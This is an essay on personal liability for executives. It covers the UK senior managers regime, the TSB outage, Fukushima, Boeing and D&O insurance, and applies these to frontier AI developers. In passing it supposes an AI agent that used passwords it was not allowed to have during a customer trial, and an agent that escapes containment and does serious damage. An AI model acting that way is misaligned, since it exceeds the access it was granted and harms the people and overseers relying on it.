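Making executives pay when their company fails could also backfire. Suppose releasing a model early would cut a struggling AI developer's chance of bankruptcy by 10 percentage points and raise the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 points. Its chief executive must pay $10 million if the company fails for any reason. On average, the early release saves her $1 million by making bankruptcy less likely and costs her at most $10,000 by making a catastrophe more likely, so the penalty would push her towards the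 release. Penalties at AI developers need to be triggered by harm or unsafe conduct, even though company failure worked well enough as a trigger for banks.

There is evidence on harm to outsiders, but it covers companies rather than individuals. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found in "The Limits of Limited Liability" (2021) that subsidiaries whose parents gained protection then increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they spent less on pollution controls and not because they produced more. So liability can affect how companies treat outsiders as well as lenders, at least when the harm is frequent and the company can afford the damages.

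Akey and Appel could detect a change that small because American factories report their toxic emissions every year. Researchers have no such record for AI catastrophes. If a pay rule cut a developer's yearly chance of causing one from 1 percent to 0.95 percent, they would need hundreds of thousands of years of company data to detect the difference. They will have to judge such rules by near misses and by what executives do before a release.

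## The UK senior managers regime in practice

Since March 2016, when the senior managers regime came into force, British regulators have judged senior bankers by the precautions they take. Parliament created the regime after a commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It is run by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The regime now also covers insurers and most other financial firms.

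### How the regime works

A regulator has to approve a person as fit and proper before she can take one of a bank's top jobs, such as chief executive, head of finance or head of operations. The chairs of the board and its main committees need approval too. Regulators can approve a person for a limited time or with conditions, but the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that they had used these powers much less often than they expected.

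Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing the areas she answers for, and the bank draws up a map showing how the statements fit together. The bank must make somebody responsible for certain areas, including its culture, its treatment of whistleblowers and its use of outside suppliers. The commission argued that unless an individual is responsible, nobody is, and these rules are meant to prevent an inquiry from finding that nobody was in charge.

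A senior manager must take reasonable steps to make sure her part of the business follows the regulators' rules. If it breaks a rule and she did not take such steps, the regulators can fine her, censure her publicly or ban her from the industry. They cannot penalise her merely because a disaster happened in her area, since reasonable steps sometimes fail.

The regulator has to prove that a senior manager failed to act reasonably. The original 2013 law would have made the manager prove that she had acted reasonably whenever her firm broke a rule in her area, but the government dropped that requirement before it took effect. The difference matters most when records are poor. Suppose a manager says she asked about a security gap and was told it had been closed, but nobody wrote anything down. She would probably win under the present rule, though she would probably have lost under the abandoned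 one.

Conduct rules apply to nearly everyone at the firm except support staff such as cleaners and receptionists. They require integrity, skill and care, and openness with regulators. Senior managers must also volunteer information that a regulator would reasonably expect, so a senior manager who concealed a serious near miss could breach the rules even if nobody had asked about it.

The regime has a middle tier, between senior managers and ordinary staff, for people whose jobs could cause significant harm, such as traders and mortgage advisers. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for the job. A firm that hires someone for a certified or senior post must also get references from her employers over the past six years. The references must include any breaches of the conduct rules, so a banker can't leave a bad record behind by changing jobs.

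The harshest penalty, in force since 2016, is up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail. No one is known to have been charged with this offence. Because it requires the bank to fail, a similar law for AI would not cover an executive whose company survived the disaster it caused.

### Less pay at risk, for less time

Banks themselves can also punish a manager through malus and clawback. Until October 2025, a bank had to defer part of a senior manager's bonus for at least seven years. ISS's *October 2025 UK Bankers' Remuneration Rules Update* (2025) puts the effective wait at eight years, because the manager had to keep her shares for another six to twelve months.

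The regulators cut the deferral period for senior bankers' bonuses to four years, effective 16 October 2025. They had first proposed five years, according to the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), but shortened it further after hearing from the industry. Senior bankers can now receive part of their deferred bonuses from the first year instead of the third. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) says the new rules also cover earlier awards that banks had not yet fully paid, so some bankers could get old bonuses sooner.

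The table shows how much of a deferred bonus a bank could still cancel, assuming equal yearly instalments.

| Time since the award | Seven-year rule | Four-year rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 100 percent | 75 percent |
| 2 years | 100 percent | 50 percent |
| 3 years | 80 percent | 25 percent |
| 4 years | 60 percent | None |
| 5 years | 40 percent | None |

A bank must defer £1.068 million of a £2 million bonus. The part of that sum still exposed to malus after three years has fallen from about £854,000 to £267,000. The seven-year minimum for clawback still applies. It is unclear whether the change makes bankers less careful, because the theory of deferral predicts that very long delays can reduce care.

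Cancelled pay can far exceed a fine. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, and set his fine at about £1.1 million, because he had approved a letter that misled the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays had already denied him £17.8 million in bonuses and shares. But a board might hesitate to cancel as much pay over a failed precaution as over misleading a regulator. The PRA found in 2020 that banks were cutting executives' pay after things went wrong, but it couldn't tell whether the regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent.

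### Many investigations and few penalties

Regulators seldom penalise senior managers. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives these figures for investigations of senior managers under the regime. The 2024 figures run to October.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Closed | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Of the 32 investigations that closed, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 to no formal action. In the other two, the FCA dropped the possible breach of the regime partway through. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) calculates that 93 percent of cases ended without action, and notes that the FCA's chief executive wanted that share to be only a third. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted that it had once investigated almost every case it received.

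The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) gives a wider count that includes everyone under the conduct rules. The regulator had opened 98 investigations by July 2025. Eight had led to fines, six of them with a ban, and 22 were still running. The FCA had also decided on some further penalties that people could still appeal.

Investigations have also been slow. Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025), a law firm's review of FCA data, reports that 101 investigations of all kinds that closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted an average of 62 months. The FCA says newer cases move faster. It opened seven new cases against senior managers in those nine months, including three chief executives, though Ashurst suspects they work at smaller firms.

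In an earlier case, Staley became the first senior manager to receive a fine. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that the two regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000.

The PRA fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808 for failing to take reasonable steps to control the bank's business. JD Supra describes this as only the third successful case against a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. A judgment-proof company can still have managers who are able to pay a fine. Linklaters' *New SMCR fine* explains that the PRA chose not to fine Wyelands, which was winding down and short of money, but did fine Hunter.

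### TSB and the weekend its systems failed

The case most like an AI release is TSB's move to a new computer system. TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, had been renting its systems from its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and run the platform with the help of 85 subcontractors.

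Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had run the Spanish arm of SABIS before he joined the bank. His statement of responsibilities made him answerable for designing and managing the move. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the move would disrupt services.

TSB planned to switch in November 2017 but wasn't ready, and Abarca played a major part in the decision to postpone. The new plan had 15 principles meant to reduce the risk, but it soon fell behind too. In January 2018 the bank's risk staff warned that switching in April would mean departing from three of the principles, for instance by running tests in parallel. Some services that TSB had already moved, including cash machines and its mobile app, were having problems.

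On 5 April SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), parts of the letter expressed good intentions or expectations rather than facts about finished work. SABIS had not completed some of the tests, and the confirmations from its most important subcontractors contained caveats. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined those confirmations critically. He also did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early problems.

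The board received a 972-page memorandum recommending that the switch go ahead. In one paragraph, Abarca vouched for SABIS and said its letter could be relied on, but neither the memorandum nor the other board papers included the letter.

TSB made the switch on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, knowing it would be practically impossible to reverse. The data moved successfully, but customers could not get into their accounts, and the problems reached all 550 branches. The failures affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took almost eight months to resolve the problems.

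| Who bore the cost | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| TSB, in compensation, extra staff, fraud and lost income, from its 2018 accounts | £330.2 million |
| TSB, in fines from the two regulators | £48.65 million |
| Abarca, in a fine from the PRA | £81,620 |

The Bank of England announced his fine in April 2023, five years after the failure. The PRA set the penalty at 15 percent of his income for the previous tax year, £777,357, which came to £116,600. It added nothing for deterrence and took off 30 percent because he settled early. He paid about five and a half weeks' income, or £1 for every £4,600 the failure cost TSB.

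The PRA found no dishonesty or recklessness. It can raise the percentage when a failure is more serious, but the calculation starts from the manager's income, not the harm. If 19 million people had lost access to their money, the fine would have started from the same £777,357. The formula therefore produces fines that fall far short of reflecting the risk. The fine is more useful as a warning to other chief information officers that a supplier's letter is not evidence.

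The fine was also unlikely. If two in 30 investigations end in a penalty and £81,620 is typical, the expected fine for a senior manager under investigation is about £5,400. Years under suspicion may well hurt her more, but they also hurt managers who did nothing wrong.

### Whether behaviour has changed

In the PRA's 2020 survey, 94 percent of senior managers and about 95 percent of firms said the regime had led to positive changes in behaviour. The FCA received 140 responses to a later review and combined the survey scores with its own interpretation of the remaining responses.

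| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The regime has made it easier to hold individuals to account | 89 percent | 2 percent |
| It has improved conduct and soundness within firms | 71 percent | 8 percent |
| It has made it easier for firms to discipline staff | 57 percent | 12 percent |

These figures may be unreliable because the firms were telling their own regulators how well the regulators' rules had worked. Lindsay Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the 120 firms behind the 95 percent figure were less than a tenth of those the PRA regulated. None of the surveys measured whether bank failures or losses to customers fell.

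Still, the answers are plausible, because much of the regime works without fines. A supervisor concerned about a weakness can look up which manager is responsible for it and question her. The manager expects this, and knows that the same supervisor may have to approve her next job. The PRA describes the regime as led by supervision rather than enforcement. However, several respondents to the FCA's review warned that the threat of enforcement was weakening because so few cases had succeeded.

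### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime on firms. The regulators began with changes within their own powers, most of which took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). These changes simplify criminal record checks and give firms more time to update paperwork, among other things.

The larger changes need legislation. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the plan:

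- Firms would be able to appoint some senior managers after their own checks and simply notify the regulators, though the managers' duties would stay the same.
- The certification scheme would move from statute into the regulators' rulebooks, and the yearly renewal would no longer be a legal requirement.
- The regulators would decide for themselves how firms must write statements of responsibilities, train staff and report breaches.

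HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the government has put these reforms into a financial services bill.

Firms told the Treasury that the yearly certificate had become a formality that added little to their own records. Some also said that individual liability and the UK's pay deferral rules put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The reforms keep the duty to take reasonable steps and the penalties for failing to do so. But they weaken regulators' ability to block unsuitable people before they start, and that ability may be the most useful part of the regime where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

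### The Mills Review and managers who use AI

The FCA has also considered whether the regime still works when firms use AI. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance, and he published his findings in July 2026 (FCA, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, 2026). Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondents wanted to change the regime's basic model. Mills agreed that it works well when AI operates in "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes", in which people still play a substantial part.

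He was less sure about more autonomous systems. CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026) reports his warning that the framework could come under growing strain as firms delegate more to AI. He recommended that the FCA clarify what it expects of senior managers when several systems make a decision together, and that firms show good results through constant monitoring rather than a single check. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks what will happen when no human is left in the loop. If an agent moves customers' savings thousands of times a day, no manager can review each transfer. Reasonable steps would probably mean setting limits, watching for odd patterns and being able to switch the agent off.

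Mills was writing about firms that use AI, and the regime doesn't cover the people who build it. If a bank's model goes wrong, the FCA can question the bank's named manager but has no similar power over the developer's head of research. The TSB case suggests that the regime could still affect developers indirectly. Abarca had to answer for trusting a supplier, so a bank manager who buys an AI model has a personal reason to ask the developer for test results and not just assurances.

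### Technology firms and Australian banks

The UK's Online Safety Act can hold managers at technology companies liable when their company doesn't answer information requests. Managers can also be liable if Ofcom formally orders the company to correct certain children's safety failings and it doesn't comply. An officer who consented to that offence or allowed it through neglect can go to prison for up to two years. Under this second rule, the officer gets a warning before becoming liable. That suits a persistent problem such as harmful videos, but the warning could come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe.

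Ofcom is not known to have prosecuted a manager under either route. Its dispute with 4chan, an American message board, suggests why a case could be difficult. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the site £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. A British prosecution poses little risk to a manager who lives in the United States and never visits Britain.

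Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is much closer to the UK's. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Senior people must register with the regulators and take reasonable steps to prevent serious failures in their areas. Their employer must defer at least 40 percent of their bonuses for four years and cut the bonuses of those who break their duties. Regulators can disqualify a person, but the law sets no fine for someone who breaches only their own duties. The government proposed such fines but later dropped them.

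Australian regulators have made little public use of their country's rules against individuals. Under an earlier version, they investigated Westpac over failures in its money laundering controls and closed the case in 2021 without taking action. Boards have done more to penalise executives. In 2025 the bank ANZ cancelled about A$13.5 million in bonuses for its former chief executive, Shayne Elliott, after a series of failures, and he sued to recover the money. A rule that requires pay cuts can evidently produce large penalties without a regulator winning a case, but the company then has to defend the cut in court.

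### A senior managers regime at an AI developer

A regulator applying the UK model to a frontier AI developer would first have to decide which jobs the regime should cover. Five jobs would account for most of the decisions that affect the risk of a catastrophe.

| Role | Answers for | Reasonable steps before a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of training | What the company trains and how | Report unexpected abilities, and stop runs that exceed the agreed limits |
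| Head of security | Protecting the weights and containing agents | Have outsiders attack the test environment, and close known gaps before agents run in it |
| Head of risk evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities | Fix the tests and pass marks in advance, and report failures in full |
| Head of release | Who gets access and when | Read the failed results, release in stages, and keep a way to withdraw the model |
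| Chief executive | Deadlines, staffing and disputes among the other four | Allow time for the tests, and record her reasons for overruling an objection |

Suppose a developer plans to release an agent in two weeks. An outside testing firm writes that it is confident the agent is safe, although two of its tests are unfinished. On three occasions in an early trial with 50 customers, the agent used passwords it was not supposed to have.

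The TSB case suggests what reasonable steps would mean here. The head of risk evaluation should wait for the two tests and ask how the testing firm reached its conclusion. The head of release should treat the three incidents as evidence about the whole system and reconsider the date. The board should see the firm's letter, with its caveats, not only a paragraph recommending the launch. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, everyone should be more demanding, because the company could not recall them, just as TSB could not return to its old systems.

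Named roles would also help in the earlier hospital example, where no single executive knew about both the security gap and the model's hacking ability. The head of security would be responsible for containment, so she would have to ask what the model could do before she let it run. If nobody were responsible for containment, the chief executive would have to explain why.

The UK regime depends on three things that AI regulators lack, the most important of which is the power to license firms. A bank needs permission to operate, so a regulator can insist on approving its managers. No authority licenses frontier AI developers in the United States, so no regulator can reject an unsuitable head of security or ban that person from the industry.

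A ban would matter much more than a fine to the richest executives. If a regulator fined Dario Amodei at the same 15 percent rate as Abarca, based on his 2025 pay, the fine would be about $2.7 million before any discount, or about 0.014 percent of the value of his shares at the offer price. But a founder who lost his job could still influence the company through his votes. UK regulators deal with this at banks by vetting anyone who wants to hold 10 percent or more of the shares or votes, and an AI regime would need something similar.

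The regime also depends on settled standards. The PRA could measure Abarca's conduct against written rules on outsourcing and against what other banks do, but experts still disagree about which tests show that an AI model is safe. A regulator could start with the developer's own safety framework, but a manager who may be held responsible for breaking it has a reason to make it vague. Standards written by someone else would avoid this problem, though they would have to change quickly as models improve.

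Finally, a regulator needs power over people abroad. British regulators can require approval for a bank's senior managers in New York because the bank wants to do business in Britain. The UK could require the same of American AI developers as a condition of selling to British customers. If it instead held only the head of a London office responsible, that person would have no say over training runs in California.

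### Paperwork and scapegoats

Critics worry that managers will spend their time preparing a defence instead of reducing the risk. Some respondents to the FCA's review said that managers might retreat into their own areas and protect themselves. The TSB case offers some support for this concern. Besides the 972-page memorandum, the bank had more than 40 reports from consultants, and its executives signed identical statements of readiness, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph on SABIS.

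Yet the PRA fined Abarca because his paperwork had too little evidence to support it. A manager who knows that an inspector will compare her signed statement with the test logs has a reason to read the logs. The complaint about paperwork is most persuasive where nobody checks it, as with the yearly certificates that firms called a formality. An AI regime could require a few documents at important moments, such as before a release, and have someone outside the company read them.

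Another worry is that people below the top will take the blame. The regulators announced no penalty against TSB's chief executive or its board, which had backed the move. Staley appears to be the only head of a large bank they have penalised under the regime, and both his cases concerned his personal conduct, not a risk Barclays had taken.

Defenders of the regime can answer that a chief executive would find it even easier to choose a scapegoat if nobody had written down who was responsible. Under the regime, a chief executive can delegate a task but must still choose a suitable person and supervise the work. At an AI developer, the most likely scapegoat is the head of risk evaluation, who may have advised against a release and been overruled. That person would be much safer if the rules made the chief executive sign any decision to overrule their advice.

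## Who paid after past disasters

An executive who was overruled before a disaster has reason to fear taking the blame for it. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in April 2010, three managers went to prison for longer than their chief executive.

The mine belonged to Massey Energy. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, had received regular reports of safety violations there. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and with misleading investors about the company's safety record, and he faced up to 30 years in prison. In December 2015 a jury convicted him only of the conspiracy, a misdemeanor. The judge gave him the maximum sentence, one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The mine's security chief had already received three years, its superintendent 21 months, and the head of another Massey business 42 months.

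Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Blankenship had caused the explosion, which made a conviction easier. But the sentence was short because Congress had made a wilful breach of mine safety rules a misdemeanor. The year in prison was probably the only part of the sentence that hurt him much. The fine came to about five days of his 2009 pay of $17.8 million, and a Delaware judge ordered Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, to keep paying his defence lawyers after it tried to stop.

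It is hard to say whether the case made other executives more careful. Deaths in American coal mines fell from 48 in 2010 to 12 in 2015, before the judge sentenced him, then to 8 in 2016, and rose to 15 in 2017. Upper Big Branch accounted for 29 of the 2010 deaths, and the industry was shrinking throughout. Famous disasters are also a biased sample, because they are the cases in which deterrence failed. If an executive closed a dangerous mine because she feared prison, there was no explosion or trial to study, so cases like this one can't show how many disasters the threat of punishment prevented.

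### The ¥13 trillion judgment

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives of the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to pay the company ¥13.321 trillion, then about $97 billion. It was the first ruling to hold former TEPCO managers liable for compensation, according to *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima* (Johnston 2022). The court reached the sum by adding up three costs the accident had imposed on TEPCO.

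| Cost | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Decommissioning the plant and treating contaminated water | ¥1.615 trillion |
| Compensation for victims | ¥7.083 trillion |
| Decontamination and storage of soil | ¥4.623 trillion |

The money would have gone to TEPCO, not directly to the victims, because shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. TEPCO could never have collected the full award. If each of the four defendants had owned ¥1 billion, their combined wealth would have covered 0.03 percent of it.

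On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, so the four owed nothing. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025). In March 2026, *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* still described the reversal as the latest step in the case.

The two courts disagreed about how strong a warning has to be before an executive must act on it. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. TEPCO's engineers applied this finding to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of 15.7 metres, when the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level.

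According to the High Court's judgment, published by Courts of Japan, the engineers presented the figure on 10 June 2008 to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They told him that a wall would have to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out on its own. The number astonished everyone from the other departments. Muto asked how reliable it was. The lead engineer replied that the 2002 assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion, but that the conclusion couldn't be ruled out scientifically and the regulator's reviewers would expect TEPCO to use it. Muto asked for more studies and did not decide whether to build anything.

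The District Court thought the executives knew enough to have a duty to order protection promptly. It excused a fifth defendant, Akio Komori, only because his failure began in about July 2010, when it was no longer clear that new defences could have prevented the accident. The High Court set a more demanding test. It weighed the enormous harm of a meltdown against TEPCO's legal duty to supply electricity, and asked whether the tsunami was foreseeable enough to create a legal obligation to act. It noted that the research body had rated its own confidence in the location and probability of such an earthquake as C, or "somewhat low", on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster planners had also objected to the assessment before it was published.

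Both positions have some merit. A study that TEPCO received in 2004 put the chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4 at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year. At that probability, the expected loss from a ¥13.3 trillion disaster is at most ¥133 million a year, roughly $1 million, which wouldn't justify a very expensive wall. But the study gave equal weight to two rival theories about where such earthquakes could occur, and its method was still experimental, so an executive could reasonably have thought the true risk was higher or lower. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely and extremely damaging. The High Court decided that they should bear none unless the warning was firm enough.

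That answer would excuse most AI executives after an unprecedented catastrophe, because a defence lawyer could find a respected scientist who had dismissed the risk, and no historical record exists to settle the matter. A penalty for skipping required tests would avoid this problem, since a court wouldn't have to judge the forecast.

Criminal charges also failed. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, but a citizens' panel voted twice to force one, and court-appointed lawyers charged three of the executives with professional negligence causing death and injury, including the deaths of 44 hospital patients in the evacuation. *News Watch*, published by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, reports that the District Court acquitted all three in 2019 and the High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. In a decision published by Courts of Japan, the Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal in March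 2025, finding no valid ground for it. CNIC complains that the defendants had delayed and rejected precautions that their employees requested.

The cases also took so long that the penalty could have had little effect on the executives it was meant for. Muto's meeting took place 14 years before the District Court's award. An executive who discounts the future at 15 percent a year would value a dollar due in 14 years at 14 cents. Tsunehisa Katsumata, the former chairman, died in October 2024 while the appeal was pending. His wife and all but one of his children renounced their inheritance, and the remaining child accepted it on terms that limit liability for his debts to the assets inherited. If the shareholders finally win, they can collect only from his estate.

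### A safety bonus for the year of Deepwater Horizon

Pay committees can penalize managers after a disaster much faster than courts can, but they don't always see a reason to. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Transocean, which owned the rig, told shareholders the following year that 2010 had been its best year for safety, and paid its executives about two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus.

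The company's formula counted how often accidents happened and how serious they could have been. Companies usually express injury frequency as the number of injuries per 200,000 hours of work. If staff work 40 million hours a year, 11 deaths add only 0.055 to that rate, so a fall in minor injuries can easily offset them. The formula therefore rewarded the executives for a fall in minor injuries in the same year that one of the company's rigs blew up. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

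Transocean had withheld all its executives' bonuses the year before, after four workers died in separate accidents, so its board could override the formula. An AI developer that paid bonuses for a low rate of incidents per million agent runs would have the same flaw, since one agent that escaped and did serious damage would count as a single incident. A better clause would cancel the whole bonus after any event on a short list, regardless of the overall incident rate.

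Nobody went to prison over the Deepwater Horizon spill. Prosecutors charged two supervisors from BP, which operated the well, with manslaughter but later dropped those charges. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor pollution charge and got probation, and a jury acquitted the other. BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter, and the disaster cost it more than $60 billion.

### Who paid for Boeing's directors

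Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for failing to oversee safety. In September 2021 a judge allowed the case to continue, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two months later the directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million, one of the largest settlements of its kind. Their insurers paid all of it. The money went to Boeing, because the shareholders had sued on its behalf, and the victims' families received none of it.

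Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost more than the board did. Boeing removed him in December 2019. He received no severance pay and forfeited unvested stock worth about $14.6 million, but he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. In 2022 he paid the SEC a $1 million penalty for misleading investors after the crashes. The forfeited stock was worth nearly 15 times as much as the penalty, and he lost it without anyone having to prove a case against him. However, he would have forfeited much the same stock if he had resigned for reasons unrelated to the crashes.

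### Thirteen cases in 25 years

The outcome for Boeing's directors was typical. In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner looked for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director (a board member with no management job) of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal costs. Because payments are often confidential, they searched court records and news reports and also interviewed insurers, brokers, and partners at 91 law firms. They found 13 cases. Ten involved a failure of oversight, the kind of failure most relevant to an AI accident.

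Investors filed 3,239 federal securities lawsuits against public companies between 1991 and 2004. Thirteen is 0.4 percent of that number, which excludes earlier suits and suits under state law. Not every suit named outside directors, so the percentage is only a rough guide to their risk.

The largest payments for failures of oversight came from the directors of two companies that collapsed after accounting frauds. Twelve WorldCom directors paid a total of $24.75 million, and ten Enron directors paid $13 million, plus $1.5 million over the company's pension plans. In both cases, the lead investors insisted on personal payments to warn other boards. Directors have paid after a trial in only one case, *Van Gorkom* (1985). Each director's share was a $135,000 gift to charity, which the company's former chief executive covered for several of them.

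Nine of the ten oversight cases involved an insolvent company. This is because a solvent company can usually pay on its directors' behalf. Black and colleagues conclude that a director with good insurance faces a serious risk only in what they call a "perfect storm":

- The company is insolvent, and the likely damages exceed its insurance.
- Investors have a strong claim, usually under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers misleading statements in the documents for a share offering.
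- The people most to blame are also rich enough to be worth pursuing.

Anthropic's directors now meet part of this description. Under Section 11, directors can be personally liable if a company's registration statement was materially misleading, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Investors have at most three years to sue, so the directors are exposed until late 2029. If Anthropic had described its safety controls falsely and a disaster then revealed this, shareholders would have a claim. But Anthropic has nearly $230 billion, so only an enormous loss would make it insolvent, while a smaller developer could become insolvent after one accident. Section 11 compensates investors who overpaid for their shares, not people injured by a model.

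The count ends in 2005 and excludes executives, who are closer to the decisions and pay somewhat more often. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors* compares several countries with very different rules and finds that outside directors rarely pay out of their own pockets in any of them, so the United States is not unusual. One reason is that market and political forces have tended to restore near-zero personal liability whenever something threatened it, according to Black and colleagues' companion paper on policy. After *Van Gorkom* alarmed boards, for example, Delaware's legislature changed the law within about a year.

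Directors nevertheless worry a good deal about lawsuits. Black and colleagues report that this fear had long been a leading reason people turned down board seats. The law may therefore deter some people more than its penalties justify. It could also deter the wrong people, if the most conscientious candidates are the most afraid.

### How the company and its insurer take over the loss

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs much of the protection they can give their managers, which has several layers.

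After *Van Gorkom*, the law changed to let a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness. Since 2022, a charter has also been able to excuse senior officers, but only when shareholders sue for their own losses rather than on the company's behalf. It can't excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing breach of the law, and it doesn't affect claims by outsiders.

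Shareholders who accuse a board of poor oversight have to prove bad faith. Under a test from the 1996 *Caremark* case, they must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for monitoring a major risk, or that they knowingly ignored its warnings. Boeing's board was vulnerable because it had no such system for aircraft safety. An AI developer whose board has a safety committee that meets regularly and reads its reports would be hard to sue this way, even if the committee made terrible decisions.

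Indemnification and insurance deal with most of what remains.

| What a manager may have to pay or suffer | Can the company cover it? | Can insurance cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fees during a case | Yes, usually in advance | Yes |
| Damages to outsiders | Yes, if she acted in good faith | Often, but not always under the directors' policy |
| Damages to the company itself | No | Yes |
| A criminal fine | Only if she acted in good faith and had no reason to think her conduct was illegal | Usually not |
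| Prison, dismissal or cancelled shares | No | No |

Boeing's settlement falls under the third row. Delaware forbids a company from reimbursing its directors for damages they owe to it, because the company would be giving back the money it received. But Delaware lets companies buy insurance for the same loss, and the insurers of Boeing's directors paid.

Insurance policies exclude fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing, but the exclusion seldom matters because it usually applies only after a court has made a final finding, and nearly all cases settle first. Suppose an executive has $5 million and a policy that pays up to $50 million. If the shareholders prove at trial that she lied on purpose, the insurer can refuse to pay and they will collect $5 million at most. If they settle, they could receive several times as much from the insurer, so they have a financial reason to drop the accusation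 that would hurt her most. The insurer also has a reason to settle, since a court might find her liable without finding that she lied, and leave the insurer owing the full $50 million.

Gaps in insurance appear when a company buys too little cover or misdescribes its business on its application. Baldwin-United, one of the companies in the study by Black and colleagues, sold directors' and officers' insurance but had bought none for its own board. Its directors had to pay their own lawyers after it went bankrupt.

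Another gap could matter more for AI. Directors' and officers' policies usually exclude claims for injury and property damage, because a company's general liability policy is supposed to cover those. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims from general liability policies. If both exclusions applied, an executive sued by people a model had injured would have to rely on her company's promise to pay, which would be worth little if the accident had bankrupted the company.

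### Forbidding insurance for the penalty

Regulators sometimes prevent employers and insurers from covering a particular penalty. UK financial rules stop firms from paying the fines that regulators impose on their staff, or insuring against them. TSB's former chief information officer therefore had to pay his £81,620 fine himself, more than Boeing's directors contributed to a $237.5 million settlement. People who settle with the SEC usually promise not to seek reimbursement for a civil penalty from an employer or an insurer.

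Such a rule would give an AI executive more financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution would cut her yearly chance of a $2 million fine from 10 percent to 8 percent. If an insurer would pay the fine, the precaution saves her nothing. If she must pay it herself, the precaution is worth $40,000 a year to her. That would offset only about half a day's delay for the executive with $250 million in the earlier example.

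A ban on insurance and reimbursement should cover penalties but not damages. If it covered both, injured people would have a claim against a person with $5 million and no insurance. Lawyers would bring fewer cases, and she might be less likely to be sued than before. If the ban covered only penalties, an insurer could pay the victims while she paid a separate penalty that nobody could reimburse.

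Her employer might respond by raising her salary. If it paid her an extra $200,000 a year to make up for a 10 percent chance of a $2 million fine, she would still lose the $2 million if fined, so she would still have a reason to be careful. She would no longer have that reason if the company waited for the fine and then gave her a $2 million "retention award". A ban would have to cover payments like that, which are easy to disguise.

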